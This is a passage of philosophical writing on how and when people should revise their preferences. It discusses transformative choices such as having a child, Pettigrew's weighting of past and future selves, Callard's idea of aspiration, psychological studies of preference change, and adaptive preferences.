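In London and Mohseni's example of bargaining, an arborist and a baker have to share an orange. At first they treat it as a single thing to divide. If each values the whole orange at 6 and takes half, each receives a payoff of 3. They then notice that the rind and the fruit can go to different people. If the baker wants only the rind, for flavouring, and the arborist wants only the fruit, for its seeds, each can have all of the part they want, and both payoffs double to 6.

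London and Mohseni use the standard Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If they would get nothing without one, the product rises from 3 × 3 = 9 to 6 × 6 = 36. The benefit depends on how much the two people's preferences differ:

| Baker's value for rind and fruit | Arborist's value for rind and fruit | Payoffs before refinement | Payoffs after refinement |
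|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| 4 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| 6 and 0 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 6 and 3 |
| 6 and 0 | 0 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 |

If they value the parts identically, they gain nothing by separating them. In the third row, only the baker benefits. London and Mohseni prove that both parties can expect to gain if they value the parts differently, but the proof assumes that each knows the other's values. In a real negotiation, the baker might pretend to want the fruit in order to get something in exchange for giving it up.

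London and Mohseni also consider zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Splitting a move into two versions may change the payoffs slightly, and the changes need not cancel out, except in games like chess, where the rules fix the payoffs. London and Mohseni conclude that both players can expect to do better if they reach the best available equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither can improve on by changing alone). The player who refines gains for the same reason as Leila. It is less clear why the opponent should gain, because the refining player picks the version they prefer, and the changes to the opponent's payoffs average out to zero.

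### Does "refine, then maximize" follow?

London and Mohseni conclude that rational choice has two stages, "refine, then maximize". The value of refining depends on whether the refined values deserve more trust than the original ones. Suppose two hospital jobs are really worth 10 each to Leila, but random errors in her reflection lead her to value one at 14 and the other at 6. Her estimates are right on average, so she meets both assumptions. She chooses the job she values at 14 and expects a gain of 4, but the job is worth 10, so she gains nothing.

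Decision analysts call this problem the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased. In their illustration, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting estimates to allow for error. If Leila did this, she would move both her valuations back towards 10.

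A pill could have the same effect as random error. Suppose Leila is indifferent between the jobs, and a pill would make her love one, chosen at random, and hate the other. This case also meets both assumptions, so by the theorem the pill is worth 4 to her, even though it is worth nothing by her present preferences.

The condition of trust that Skyrms describes would exclude both cases. Applied to values, it requires Leila to value office work at 14 now, on the supposition that she will come to value it at 14. The Refinement Reflection Principle is weaker, because it requires only that her later value for volunteering as a whole match her present one on average. London and Mohseni supplement this principle by treating a person's present values as a coarse part of a complete valuation, the one they would have after considering every distinction. Refinement then uncovers more of that existing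 valuation. But people seem to form some preferences while reflecting, and in those cases there may be no existing preference to uncover.

Even where the refined values are authoritative, a supporter of version 2 of the common view can accept the theorem. Leila uses the preferences she already has to weigh the expected gain from thinking against what she would give up to do it. She treats thinking as one of her options and chooses it when it serves those preferences best. London and Mohseni compare her situation to the paradox of hedonism, in which people who care only about pleasure get less of it than people who also care about something else, such as winning at chess. The comparison is loose, because Leila doesn't have to care about anything new.

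The theorem extends the case for revision to people whose preferences are already consistent. Savage reflected because his choices conflicted with his theory, and the candidate in the money pump has a reason to reflect because the three preferences form a cycle. Leila's preferences are consistent, but she can still expect to do better by examining them. Consistency is therefore not a sufficient reason to act on one's preferences as they stand, and an economist who treats them as given may be leaving out a step that a rational person would take.

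The theorem gives much less support to the stronger claim that reason can correct fundamental preferences. The baker wanted rind from the start, and Omar cared about honesty and kindness throughout. Hume's character who prefers the destruction of the world could distinguish faster from slower ways of destroying it, find out which he likes better, and expect to gain by doing so.

London and Mohseni also exclude experiences that transform what a person cares about. They treat later values as a more detailed version of present ones. That is reasonable for Leila's choice between two hospital jobs, but much less so for someone who is deciding whether to have a child and expects to care afterwards about things that don't matter to them now.

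## Which preferences should decide a choice that will change them?

Suppose Nora is deciding whether to have a child. She likes her present life, and rates staying childless at 8 and becoming a parent at 4. But she has watched several friends turn into devoted parents, and expects she would too. If she has a child, she will come to rate parenthood at 10, and if she doesn't, her rating of childlessness will fall to 7.

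| | Rating of parenthood | Rating of childlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Nora now | 4 | 8 |
| Nora later, with a child | 10 | 2 |
| Nora later, without a child | 3 | 7 |

Suppose a woman now rates staying childless above becoming a parent, but as a parent she would be more satisfied with her life than she would ever be without children. More information can't resolve this conflict, because the example assumes that she already knows how she will feel in either case.

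Sometimes a person's preferences will change no matter what they choose. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind. Years later, he is middle-aged and cynical, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

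Normally, the person we made a promise to can release us from it. A friend who has promised never to give a smoker cigarettes can ignore the smoker's begging, because addiction clouds judgment. The older Russian's judgment is sound, but Parfit suggests that his wife may still feel bound, because she made her promise to a young man who, in a sense, no longer exists. On Parfit's view, a person's survival over time consists largely in psychological connections such as memories, intentions and character traits. These connections can be stronger or weaker, so we can describe a life as a series of successive selves, much as we divide English history into Anglo-Saxon and medieval England.

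The example is less convincing with the politics reversed. If a young reactionary made his wife promise to stop a kinder later self from giving the land away, few people would want her to keep the promise. Readers may side with the young socialist because they prefer his ideals, not because an earlier self has any special authority over a later one.

### Two kinds of ignorance

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that choices like Nora's lie outside ordinary decision theory. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Choosing between identical boxes of corn flakes on a supermarket shelf is an example of a small decision (Oxford University Press, 2021). It would be silly to deliberate, so the shopper just picks one. The decision about the umbrella is middle-sized. A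 big decision changes the beliefs and desires the person would use to judge it.

In one of Ullmann-Margalit's cases, a man puts off having children because he doesn't want to become boring, like his friends who have them. Then he has a child, becomes boring, and is happy. To call his decision rational, we have to adopt the standpoint of either the Old Person he was before the child or the New Person he became, and they disagree.

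The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a separate difficulty about transformative experiences. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have known without it, and *personally* transformative if it changes what they care about most. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative. Joining the police may be mainly personally transformative, because a recruit may know roughly what the work involves but still come to value conformity more. Falling in love can be both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out, and having a first child is both for most people.

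Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that the first kind of ignorance is enough to undermine the usual way of deciding whether to have a child, in which prospective parents imagine what having one would be like for them and compare it with staying childless. Paul likens them to Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary can't know what seeing red is like, so she can't know whether it will delight or terrify her, or how intensely. Similarly, someone who can't know what having their own child is like can't give it a value, and so can't compare it with anything. Choosing not to have a child on this basis is therefore no more rational than choosing to have one.

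Paul denies that babysitting or listening to parents would help, because neither is enough like having one's own child. The usual rules for choosing under ignorance don't help either. A cautious diner can order the dish whose worst result is least bad, but only with some idea of how bad each result would be. Labelling the possible outcomes "delicious" and "disgusting" isn't enough, because the diner also needs to know how delicious or how disgusting. Guessing the right value by luck wouldn't make the guess reasonable.

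One reply, which Pettigrew (2018) defends in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, is to treat the value itself as uncertain. Suppose the evidence suggests that three in four people like Nora come to rate parenthood at 12, and the rest rate it at 4. The expected rating of parenthood is then 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10, which is the figure in the table. Paul objects that someone who chooses this way defers to other people's values and makes an inauthentic decision. Pettigrew agrees that a few crude statistics would not justify Nora's estimate, but thinks better evidence could.

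Pettigrew's reply seems right but incomplete. Nora can choose without knowing how she will rate parenthood, just as the walker can choose without knowing whether it will rain. She needs evidence about people who resemble her in the relevant ways, and the harder problem is to tell which ways are relevant. Paul's argument also applies only to people who base their choice on what having a child would be like. A farmer who wants an heir has another reason, though Paul would answer that it still has to be weighed against an experience of unknown value.

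The second difficulty would remain even if Nora were certain of every number in the table, because she would still have to decide which of them should count.

### Judging by present or by later preferences

The simplest answer, in line with Parfit's present-aim theory, is that Nora should act on her present preferences and stay childless. But acting on later preferences looks better in Pettigrew's example, where a friend offers on Monday to deliver ice cream on Friday. Someone who likes lemon sorbet best on Mondays and dark chocolate best on Fridays should obviously ask for the chocolate.

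Voorhoeve's distinction between *limited* and *extended* preferences, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, helps explain why the ice cream case is easier. Limited preferences are about which situation to be in, with what the person cares about held fixed. Extended preferences are also about what kind of person to be, so someone can prefer being a poor artist who loves art to being a rich banker who doesn't. The limited preferences of the person ordering ice cream change between Monday and Friday, but on both days that person wants to enjoy dessert. Nora's extended preferences would change as well.

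Voorhoeve's main example is a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's values. Each outlook has a scale from 0, the worst combination of life and values, to 1, the best. The artist rates his present life at 0.8 and the banker's life at 0.3, whereas the banker would rate his own life at 1. Becoming a banker is therefore a loss of 0.5 by the artist's present standards, but a gain of 0.2 if each life is rated by the standards he would hold while living it.

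Voorhoeve finds fault with both standards. If later preferences decide, the artist's interest in what sort of person he becomes is ignored, although it is part of any serious commitment. Loving someone, for instance, involves wanting to go on loving them. If the artist's preferences decide, then once he is a banker we have to judge his life by values he no longer holds and say he would be better off if he became an artist again. Averaging his preferences over time doesn't work either. If he was an artist for thirty years and has been a banker for ten, evening classes in art appreciation would count as good for him, though he sees no point in them.

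Voorhoeve asks how to measure welfare for purposes of justice, and concludes that we should use a list of widely valued goods such as health, leisure and success in one's main projects. The objection to relying on present preferences is weaker when the question is how to choose, because if the artist turns down business school and keeps his values, there will never be a banker whose values he ignored. The objection is stronger in the case of the young Russian, whose older self will exist whatever he signs.

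People who go by later preferences often tell themselves "I'll be glad I did it", but Nora would be glad whichever she chose. With a child, she would rate parenthood above childlessness by 10 to 2, and without one, she would rate childlessness above parenthood by 7 to 3. Pettigrew uses the case of Deborah to show how badly this reasoning can go wrong. Deborah wants to become pregnant but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she conceived now, she would come to love that particular child and be glad she hadn't waited, but that future gladness is a terrible reason not to wait.

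Nora could instead compare how satisfied she would be in each case, which favours parenthood by 10 to 7. But the same comparison would also favour the artist becoming a banker, and anyone taking the contentment pill. It can also give too little weight to present projects. Pettigrew imagines a woman who longs to have written a novel, but knows that she will stop caring about it once it is finished. She will never have what she wants while she still wants it, yet it hardly seems irrational for her to write the book.

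Nora might also decide by asking which preferences she would like to have. Pettigrew thinks this approach is close to Ullmann-Margalit's own. But preferences about preferences can change along with the rest. Nora may be content now with not wanting a child, and just as content later with wanting one.

### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Maden (2024) explains in *Laurie Ann Paul on How to Approach Transformative Decisions* that Paul's own answer is to ask whether discovering what a new life is like is worthwhile in itself, rather than to compare the two lives. Nora can answer that question now, because she knows how much she likes finding things out and how attached she is to her current life.

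*Aspiration summary* (thiagovscoelho, 2023) describes several objections to this answer by the philosopher Agnes Callard. The first is that Paul's answer helps only when one option is to stay the same. For someone choosing between becoming a monk and becoming a father, both options would involve discovery. Callard also doubts that staying the same is usually possible. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* makes a similar point with the example of his mother, who never learned to swim and grew more afraid of water as she aged. Someone who avoids every transformation at twenty will be a different, and probably more timid, person at fifty.

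Callard's most damaging objection is that the answer gives no way to distinguish one transformation from another. Nora could discover a great deal by having a child, but also by joining a closed religious order or spending ten years at sea. People who want children usually want to be parents, and would not accept just any equally surprising life instead. A taste for discovery can reasonably tip a close decision, but people mostly care about other things when they decide.

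### Giving weight to every self

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for the group. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he compares the present self to someone who holds power for a while and then hands it to a successor.

The present self should use its own beliefs, because all the selves want beliefs to be accurate and the present self has the best evidence available. Averaging beliefs with those of a less informed past self would only make them worse. But the selves want different things, so one of them could complain if the decision ignored its values. Pettigrew therefore takes a weighted average of their ratings. For each possible outcome, he counts only the selves who would exist in it:

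value of an outcome = sum over selves of (weight of self × that self's rating of the outcome)

If the outcome of an act is uncertain, the decision-maker then takes the expected value in the usual way. Suppose that Nora has just two selves to consider, and gives weight w to her present self and 1 − w to her later one:

- Parenthood: 4w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 6w
- Childlessness: 8w + 7(1 − w) = 7 + w

The two are equal when 10 − 6w = 7 + w, which gives w = 3/7, or about 0.43. Nora should have a child if her present self gets less than that weight, and stay childless if it gets more.

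| Weight on the present self | Parenthood | Childlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 1/4 | 8.5 | 7.25 |
| 3/7 | 7.43 | 7.43 |
| 1/2 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |

The first row corresponds to going by later preferences, and the last row to going by present ones. The calculation ignores how a later self would rate the life she did not choose, so it makes no difference whether Nora would be glad of her choice. Pettigrew defends this feature with two imaginary menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and chocolate ice cream even more, and then eat lemon sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, but chocolate slightly less, and then eat chocolate ice cream. The first menu is clearly the better dinner, even though you would wish you were eating the chocolate.

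Past selves can count too. Pettigrew compares them to a grandmother who gave up her own interests to educate her granddaughter and hoped the girl would go to university. The granddaughter may reasonably give some weight to that hope after the grandmother's death. Suppose that Nora likewise still benefits from sacrifices made by her past self, who longed for children and rated parenthood at 9 and childlessness at 3. If her past self gets a weight of 0.2, her present self 0.5 and her later self 0.3, parenthood scores 6.8 and childlessness 6.7. If the past self is left out and the other two weights stay in the same proportion, parenthood scores 6.25 and childlessness 7.6.

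The result can also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Pettigrew considers adopting a girl called Sophie, who may be an introvert or an extrovert. As a parent, he would grow attached to whichever temperament the evidence suggested, and the evidence might mislead him. If he describes the outcome simply as adopting Sophie, every self rates it at 2, against 1 for not adopting. If he considers the two temperaments separately, some selves are attached to the wrong one, and adopting scores 0. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves cares about.

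### Scales, weights and claims

Nora's calculation makes sense only if a 10 from her later self means more than an 8 from her present self. But the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. If her later self's 10 corresponds to only 6 on her present scale, parenthood scores 6 − 2w, and childlessness scores higher at any weight.

Pettigrew rejects comparing selves by setting each one's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, a scale Voorhoeve uses within each outlook. If a man imagines a more horrible fate than any he had thought of before, it becomes his new 0, and his rating for lemon ice cream rises although he likes it no more than before. Nora also cannot simply look for outcomes that she will value equally before and after the change. She may enjoy ice cream as much as ever, but a full description of any outcome in which she eats it also includes whether she has a child.

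Pettigrew's solution is to compare differences. Before becoming a parent, Nora valued being childless with a good job at 8 and being childless and out of work at 2. As a parent, she might judge that parenthood had risen in her estimation by as much as the gap between those two. Parenthood started at 4, so it would now be at 4 + 6 = 10 on her old scale. A second comparison of this kind would fix the rest of the new scale. This is an ingenious way to link the two scales, but Nora's later self is in the best position to make the comparison, and she has to decide before that self exists. She would have to rely on what other parents say about how their own values changed.

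Choosing the weights is a bigger problem. Pettigrew thinks rationality places very few limits on them, and discusses considerations that might guide people's choices. Giving every year equal weight would leave the present with little influence, though it seems fair. If Nora's ratings from next year on stayed the same for forty years, this year would get 1/41 of the weight, and parenthood would score higher, by 9.85 to 7.02. Equal weights also make it too easy to abandon one's values. If someone living under an oppressive regime could come to love it enough, doing so might have a higher average than working for reform.

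To avoid this, Pettigrew follows Parfit and suggests giving less weight to selves who are less closely connected to the present one, including those with very different values. The weights may then differ between the options. Suppose Nora would normally give her present self a weight of 0.4 and her later self 0.6, so that parenthood wins by 7.6 to 7.4. If she lowers the later parent's weight to 0.5 because that self's values are so different from hers, parenthood's score falls to 7 and childlessness wins.

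The same idea supports the young Russian. Say he rates giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 2, while his older self would rate these at 1 and 9. With equal weights, the two options tie. If the older self instead rated keeping the land at 100, keeping it would win unless his share of the weight fell below about 0.075. Pettigrew says that as a later self's values grow more extreme, its weight shrinks enough to compensate, but nothing in the idea of closeness guarantees this.

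Two people with Nora's ratings could therefore make opposite choices, and Pettigrew could not call either irrational. Worse, Nora could first decide what to do and then pick a weight to justify it. The calculation can still help her see what her choice implies. For example, if she thinks her later self matters at least as much as her present one, her present self gets at most half the weight, and childlessness can win by no more than 7.5 to 7.

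A follower of Hume may say that the weights only express how much Nora now cares about her later selves. Her present all-things-considered preference would then decide the choice, as in version 2 of the common view. The 8 and the 4 would only measure her preferences before she took those selves into account. Pettigrew's view differs only if Nora owes her other selves something whether or not she cares about them. He thinks people have something like a moral duty to their future selves, because their decisions affect those selves.

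But, as with the contentment pill, it is hard to see why Nora owes anything to a later self who will never exist if she stays childless. Pettigrew discusses a related worry that Cass Sunstein and Paul raised about nudges, which are policies that steer people's choices without removing options. One test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards, but they may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

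Ignoring such selves altogether would be a mistake. If Nora expected to find parenthood unbearable, that would be a strong reason against it, even though the miserable parent would exist only if she had the child. One could hold that a self the choice creates has a claim not to suffer, but no claim to be created and satisfied. On that view, the later parent's 10 should not count in favour of having a child. The later childless self is closer to the present one, but its preferences also depend partly on the choice. If neither later rating counts unless it is bad, only Nora's present preference for staying childless remains to guide her. Like the preference-affecting answer to the contentment pill, this gives her little reason to grow in ways she doesn't already favour.

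### Aspiration

Callard thinks it is misleading to picture Nora considering parenthood as an outsider, then making a single decision, then undergoing a change. Callard argues that this picture exaggerates both Nora's ignorance before the decision and her passivity after it. People who become parents have usually spent years among families, looked after other people's children and imagined having their own. They keep learning to be parents long after the birth. A decision such as giving up contraception is a dramatic moment in the middle of this process.

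Callard calls the process *aspiration* and defines it as the work of acquiring a value. An aspirant only partly grasps the value and is trying to grasp it better, whereas someone who joins a gym to get into the habit of exercising already appreciates what they are trying to become.

Callard's example is a student in a music appreciation class. A student who wants only a good grade is missing the point of the class, and one who already loves the music for its own sake doesn't need it. The good student uses the grade to make herself listen, but would be dissatisfied with herself if the grade were all she got out of the class. Callard calls her reason *proleptic*, meaning that it stands in for a better reason she can't yet fully appreciate.

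Aspiration is different from drifting into a new interest. Someone might start going to a cinema for the walk there and gradually come to love the films without trying to, whereas the aspirant is trying all along. She may rely on a teacher's judgment, but expects to need it less as she learns to hear things for herself. She can also fail. Callard's example is Alcibiades, the ambitious young Athenian in Plato's *Symposium*, who pursued wisdom when he was with Socrates but honour the rest of the time.

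Decision theory can describe much of what the student does. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the class will lead her to rate classical music at 10, and a 40% chance that she will keep rating it at 2. Her expected rating is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, which she can compare with the effort of taking the class. If we treat each term of the class as a new choice, with new probabilities and ratings, we might predict quite accurately when she will give up.

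But the calculation treats her future love of music as a prize, so a pill that produced the same rating overnight would do just as well. The student wants to understand something about the music that she thinks she is missing. She also regards her present rating as immature, whereas in decision theory a person's ratings are the standard for judging everything else. London and Mohseni's Refinement Reflection Principle would require her to raise her rating now if she expects it to rise later. She can't simply do that, because she would be taking the class to learn to appreciate the music.

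We could represent her as uncertain how much the music is worth, and treat her later ratings as better evidence of its worth. This captures her attitude well, but it assumes that music has a value independent of her preferences, which Parfit would allow and Pettigrew's theory does not. Without that assumption, her later self merely has different tastes, and she has no reason to defer to it.

Followers of Hume can say that the student already has an ordinary desire to come to love music and takes the class to satisfy it. Callard answers that this desire may depend on something else the student wants, such as looking cultured, and would then motivate her only as far as that other aim requires. If the student wants to love music for its own sake, she already has some idea of what there is to love about it, and her reason is proleptic. Callard's argument shows that the student may not be able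 to tell from her existing desires what would count as success, though it doesn't refute followers of Hume, who can accept a vague desire as a desire.

Callard's account fits gradual changes better than sudden ones. A woman who becomes pregnant by accident may have to decide within weeks whether to have the child, without ever having aspired to be a mother. The account also gives little guidance on which values are worth the effort of acquiring. A recruit to a cult may only dimly understand the leader's teaching, see his doubts as signs of immaturity, and work for years to overcome them. He reasons much as the music student does, so if her effort is more reasonable than his, it must be because of what each of them is trying to value or how they test it along the way.

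## When is a change of preference an improvement?

Callard's music student and the recruit to a cult both work to acquire a value they barely understand. Most people would call the student's change an improvement and the recruit's a misfortune, but it is hard to say why. People reason their way to few of their preferences, and many of the others seem fine, so the difference can't simply be that good changes come from reasoning.

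### Change without reflection

Repeated exposure can change what a person likes without any argument. In 2003, the psychologist Jane Wardle and colleagues ran a trial with 156 children aged two to six and their parents. Some parents offered their child a taste of the same unpopular vegetable every day for two weeks. These children's liking for it rose more than that of children whose parents received only nutritional advice or nothing.

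Habit can also make people act as if they had a preference that they lack. In a 2011 study, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they disliked the stale popcorn. In a meeting room, people with this habit ate less of the stale popcorn. People who infer what they want from what they do may therefore mistake a habit for a preference.

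Choosing something also seems to make people like it more. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked women students to rate household appliances, let each of them choose one of two to take home, and then asked for new ratings. On average, they rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists cited this kind of result for decades as evidence that choices change preferences.

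In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the design would produce this result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman rates two posters 6 each, but her ratings are imprecise, and accurate ones would be 7 for the first and 5 for the second. She will probably choose the first. If her second ratings are accurate, the gap will grow by 2 points, though she likes each poster exactly as much as before. Chen and Risen found that the gap also grew among people who chose only after giving both sets of ratings, so their choice could not have influenced the ratings.

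Later researchers used designs that avoid this problem. In one study, Tali Sharot and colleagues told participants that they were choosing between holiday destinations whose names flashed by too quickly to read. The screen actually showed only nonsense, so the choices couldn't have reflected any existing preference. Participants still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they believed they had chosen. In 2021, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 studies that avoid the flaw, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. So choices do seem to change preferences, although Brehm's experiment couldn't show it.

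### Do people see their own changes coming?

People can approve or reject a change in themselves in advance only if they foresee it. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue that people are bad at predicting how much they will change. The researchers surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, asking some how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. They compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the reports of 40-year-olds, since both concern the decade between 30 and 40. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older reported.

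In one of the surveys, 7,130 people answered questions about their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and the results showed the same pattern. In an experiment with 170 people, some participants would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others would pay only $80 on average for a concert in the coming week by the band they had liked best ten years earlier.

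The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected that the surveys of personality and values confuse how much people expect to change with the difference between their current score and their best prediction of their future score. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) gives the example of a person who scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to move by 15 points in ten years, but has no idea in which direction. The person's best prediction is 50, so the researchers would record an expected change of zero. Similarly, if someone thinks each of five favourites has a 40% chance of changing, the best answer for each one is "the same", though the person expects two of them to change.

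Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, adds that the concert comparison is unfair because people know how their old favourite band turned out and may already have seen it several times.

Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They asked 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", which doesn't require naming a direction, and again people predicted less change than they reported. To check people's memories, they also used a separate study that had tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where a higher figure means less change. In their own survey, the agreement was 0.51 between current and remembered personality, and 0.65 between current and predicted personality. People therefore seem to remember about the right amount of change and predict too little, although Ellenberg's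 objection applies to the prediction here as well.

Following the same people over time is better. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On average, both groups changed more than they had predicted, and they were particularly bad at foreseeing changes for the worse. In the first group, some people's personality ratings fell over the year, by an average of 12 points out of 100, though these people had predicted a rise of nearly 4. Those whose ratings rose, by an average of 13 points, had predicted a rise of nearly 8.

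Some of this measured change must be random error, because people's answers to short personality questions vary even over two weeks. The general pattern did not hold for a longer, more reliable questionnaire.

In *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) looked at 2,390 American adults who had predicted how satisfied they would be with their lives. Nine years later, their satisfaction had changed by an average of 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with the average change of 0.82 they had expected. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) take averages like these to support their original finding. But only 36% of participants had expected too little change, while 38% had been about right and 26% had expected too much.

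People probably underestimate how much they will change, especially for the worse, but by less than the 2013 surveys suggest. The two studies that followed people over time did not ask about preferences between particular things, such as bands or foods, so the evidence about those preferences is weaker.

### Sour grapes

Some unreflective changes look suspicious because they fit a person's circumstances too neatly. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The fox changes his belief about the grapes, but he could also have just stopped wanting them. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to introduce adaptive preferences, which change to fit what is available. Elster thought they arise from an unconscious urge to escape the frustration of wanting what one can't have.

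Elster contrasted unnoticed adaptation with *character planning*, in which people deliberately shape their desires to suit their possibilities, as the Stoics recommended. Suppose two runners have ruined their knees. Some months later, the first finds herself saying that running was always boring. The second decides that it is no use longing to run, so she joins a swimming club and works at enjoying swimming. Both have stopped wanting to run, but the second can still say that running is wonderful. Elster observed that unnoticed adaptation usually downgrades the option that is out of reach, whereas character planning usually upgrades the ones within reach.

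Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning by asking whether the change would reverse if the circumstances did. Someone who moves from the country to the city may come to prefer the city. If she would prefer the country again after moving back, she has merely adapted, but if she would still prefer the city after living in both places, she has probably learned something.

Adaptive preferences are a problem for anyone who measures well-being by whether people have what they want. Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. The respondents were describing their health rather than their preferences, but people who don't notice a deprivation are unlikely to want relief from it.

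Adapting to a real limit can be reasonable even if it happens unnoticed. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that people can have good reason to act on an adaptive preference that they would endorse on reflection. If the first runner works out why she lost interest in running, she may be grateful for the change, because her knees won't recover and wanting to run again would only make her miserable.

This defence is much weaker when other people have imposed the limit and could remove it. A worker who no longer wants fair pay is less frustrated, but is also less likely to ask for it, which helps to keep the limit in place. Reflection may not reveal this, because the worker may sincerely endorse being someone who doesn't make a fuss.

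Dismissing other people's preferences as adaptive can also be disrespectful. Uma Narayan wrote in 2002 about women in a religious community in Delhi who wear the veil. Many of them find it uncomfortable and know that they would face serious social consequences if they gave it up, but they also value it as a sign of respectability. An outsider who treats their choice as the product of a damaged mind overlooks that they have weighed it up. Serene Khader similarly argues that what looks like an adaptive preference is often a sensible choice from a bad set of options. A woman who eats last because her husband would otherwise beat her may still very much want to eat first.

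Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that people often misuse the idea of adaptive preference in discussions of disability. Many disabled people say that they are content and wouldn't choose to be cured. People who discount this as adaptation usually do so because they already believe that disability makes a life worse. By the same reasoning, one could discount a gay person's contentment in a society where being gay is considered a misfortune. Barnes accepts that people adapt to bad circumstances, but argues that a critic needs evidence about how a preference was formed and can't infer a bad origin from disapproval of the preference.

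### Four tests, two cases

One can judge a change of preference without assuming what people should want. One can ask whether the person approves of the change afterwards, whether they would have approved beforehand, whether better information produced it, or whether they could inspect and resist the process that produced it.

Suppose Maya is twelve and hates novels. Her school makes her read one every month. Her teacher asks what she thinks of each book, takes her complaints seriously, and never marks her down for disliking one. By eighteen, she would rather read than do almost anything else.

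Viktor is twenty and lonely, and longs to become a different person. He signs up for a three-month retreat with a sect. The leaders let him sleep only four hours a night, take away his phone, and make him apologise in public whenever he expresses a doubt. He comes out caring more about the sect than about his family, his studies or his health.

| Test | Maya's schooling | Viktor's retreat |
|---|---|---|
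| Approval afterwards | passes | passes |
| Approval beforehand | fails | passes |
| Better information | mostly passes | fails if his devotion rests on false beliefs |
| A process the person could inspect and resist | mostly passes | fails |

**Approval afterwards** is the easiest test to apply, but the least useful here. Both of them are glad they changed, and Viktor is probably the more fervent. The experiments on choice suggest that people come to like what they chose, so they would have been glad to some extent whatever they had done. A stricter test asks whether they still approve once they know what caused the change, much as Nozick required desires to be in equilibrium with beliefs about their causes. But Viktor could pass this test too. He knows exactly how little he slept, and he approves of it because the leaders taught him that exhaustion purifies the mind.

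The test of **approval beforehand** gives the wrong answer in both cases. Maya would have refused, whereas Viktor begged the sect to change him. Counting only informed approval would help with Viktor, who might have stayed away if he had known about the apologies. But Maya would have refused even with a full description. At twelve, she would have been appalled to hear that she would one day spend her Saturdays reading Jane Austen. Her parents could approve for her, but parents can also approve of bad changes, as some do when they send their children to sects. Even adults foresee their own changes imperfectly, and the test, like version 2 of the common view, rules out too much growth.

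**Better information** is a better test. Maya now knows what novels are like, which she didn't at twelve. If Viktor is devoted to the sect because he believes that its leader can cure cancer, learning the truth would probably end his devotion. But if the sect taught only that silence and obedience are the highest goods, there might be no fact that would change his mind. Maya, too, may have come to love novels largely because they grew familiar, like the children who came to like vegetables. The test would then imply that her love of reading is no improvement, which would be an odd conclusion. The test also may not exclude Carlsmith's corrupting novel, which contains no falsehoods.

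One test of a change is whether it came about through **a process the person could inspect and resist**, whatever the change was. Nora Ammann, who writes about how AI systems might affect human values, defends a version of this test. In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) first argues that people's values can develop in more than one direction. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might come to believe that only a powerful state can keep people safe. If both outcomes were really possible, neither adult can claim to have become what the child was all along, so we can't call a change an improvement merely because it brings out a hidden value.

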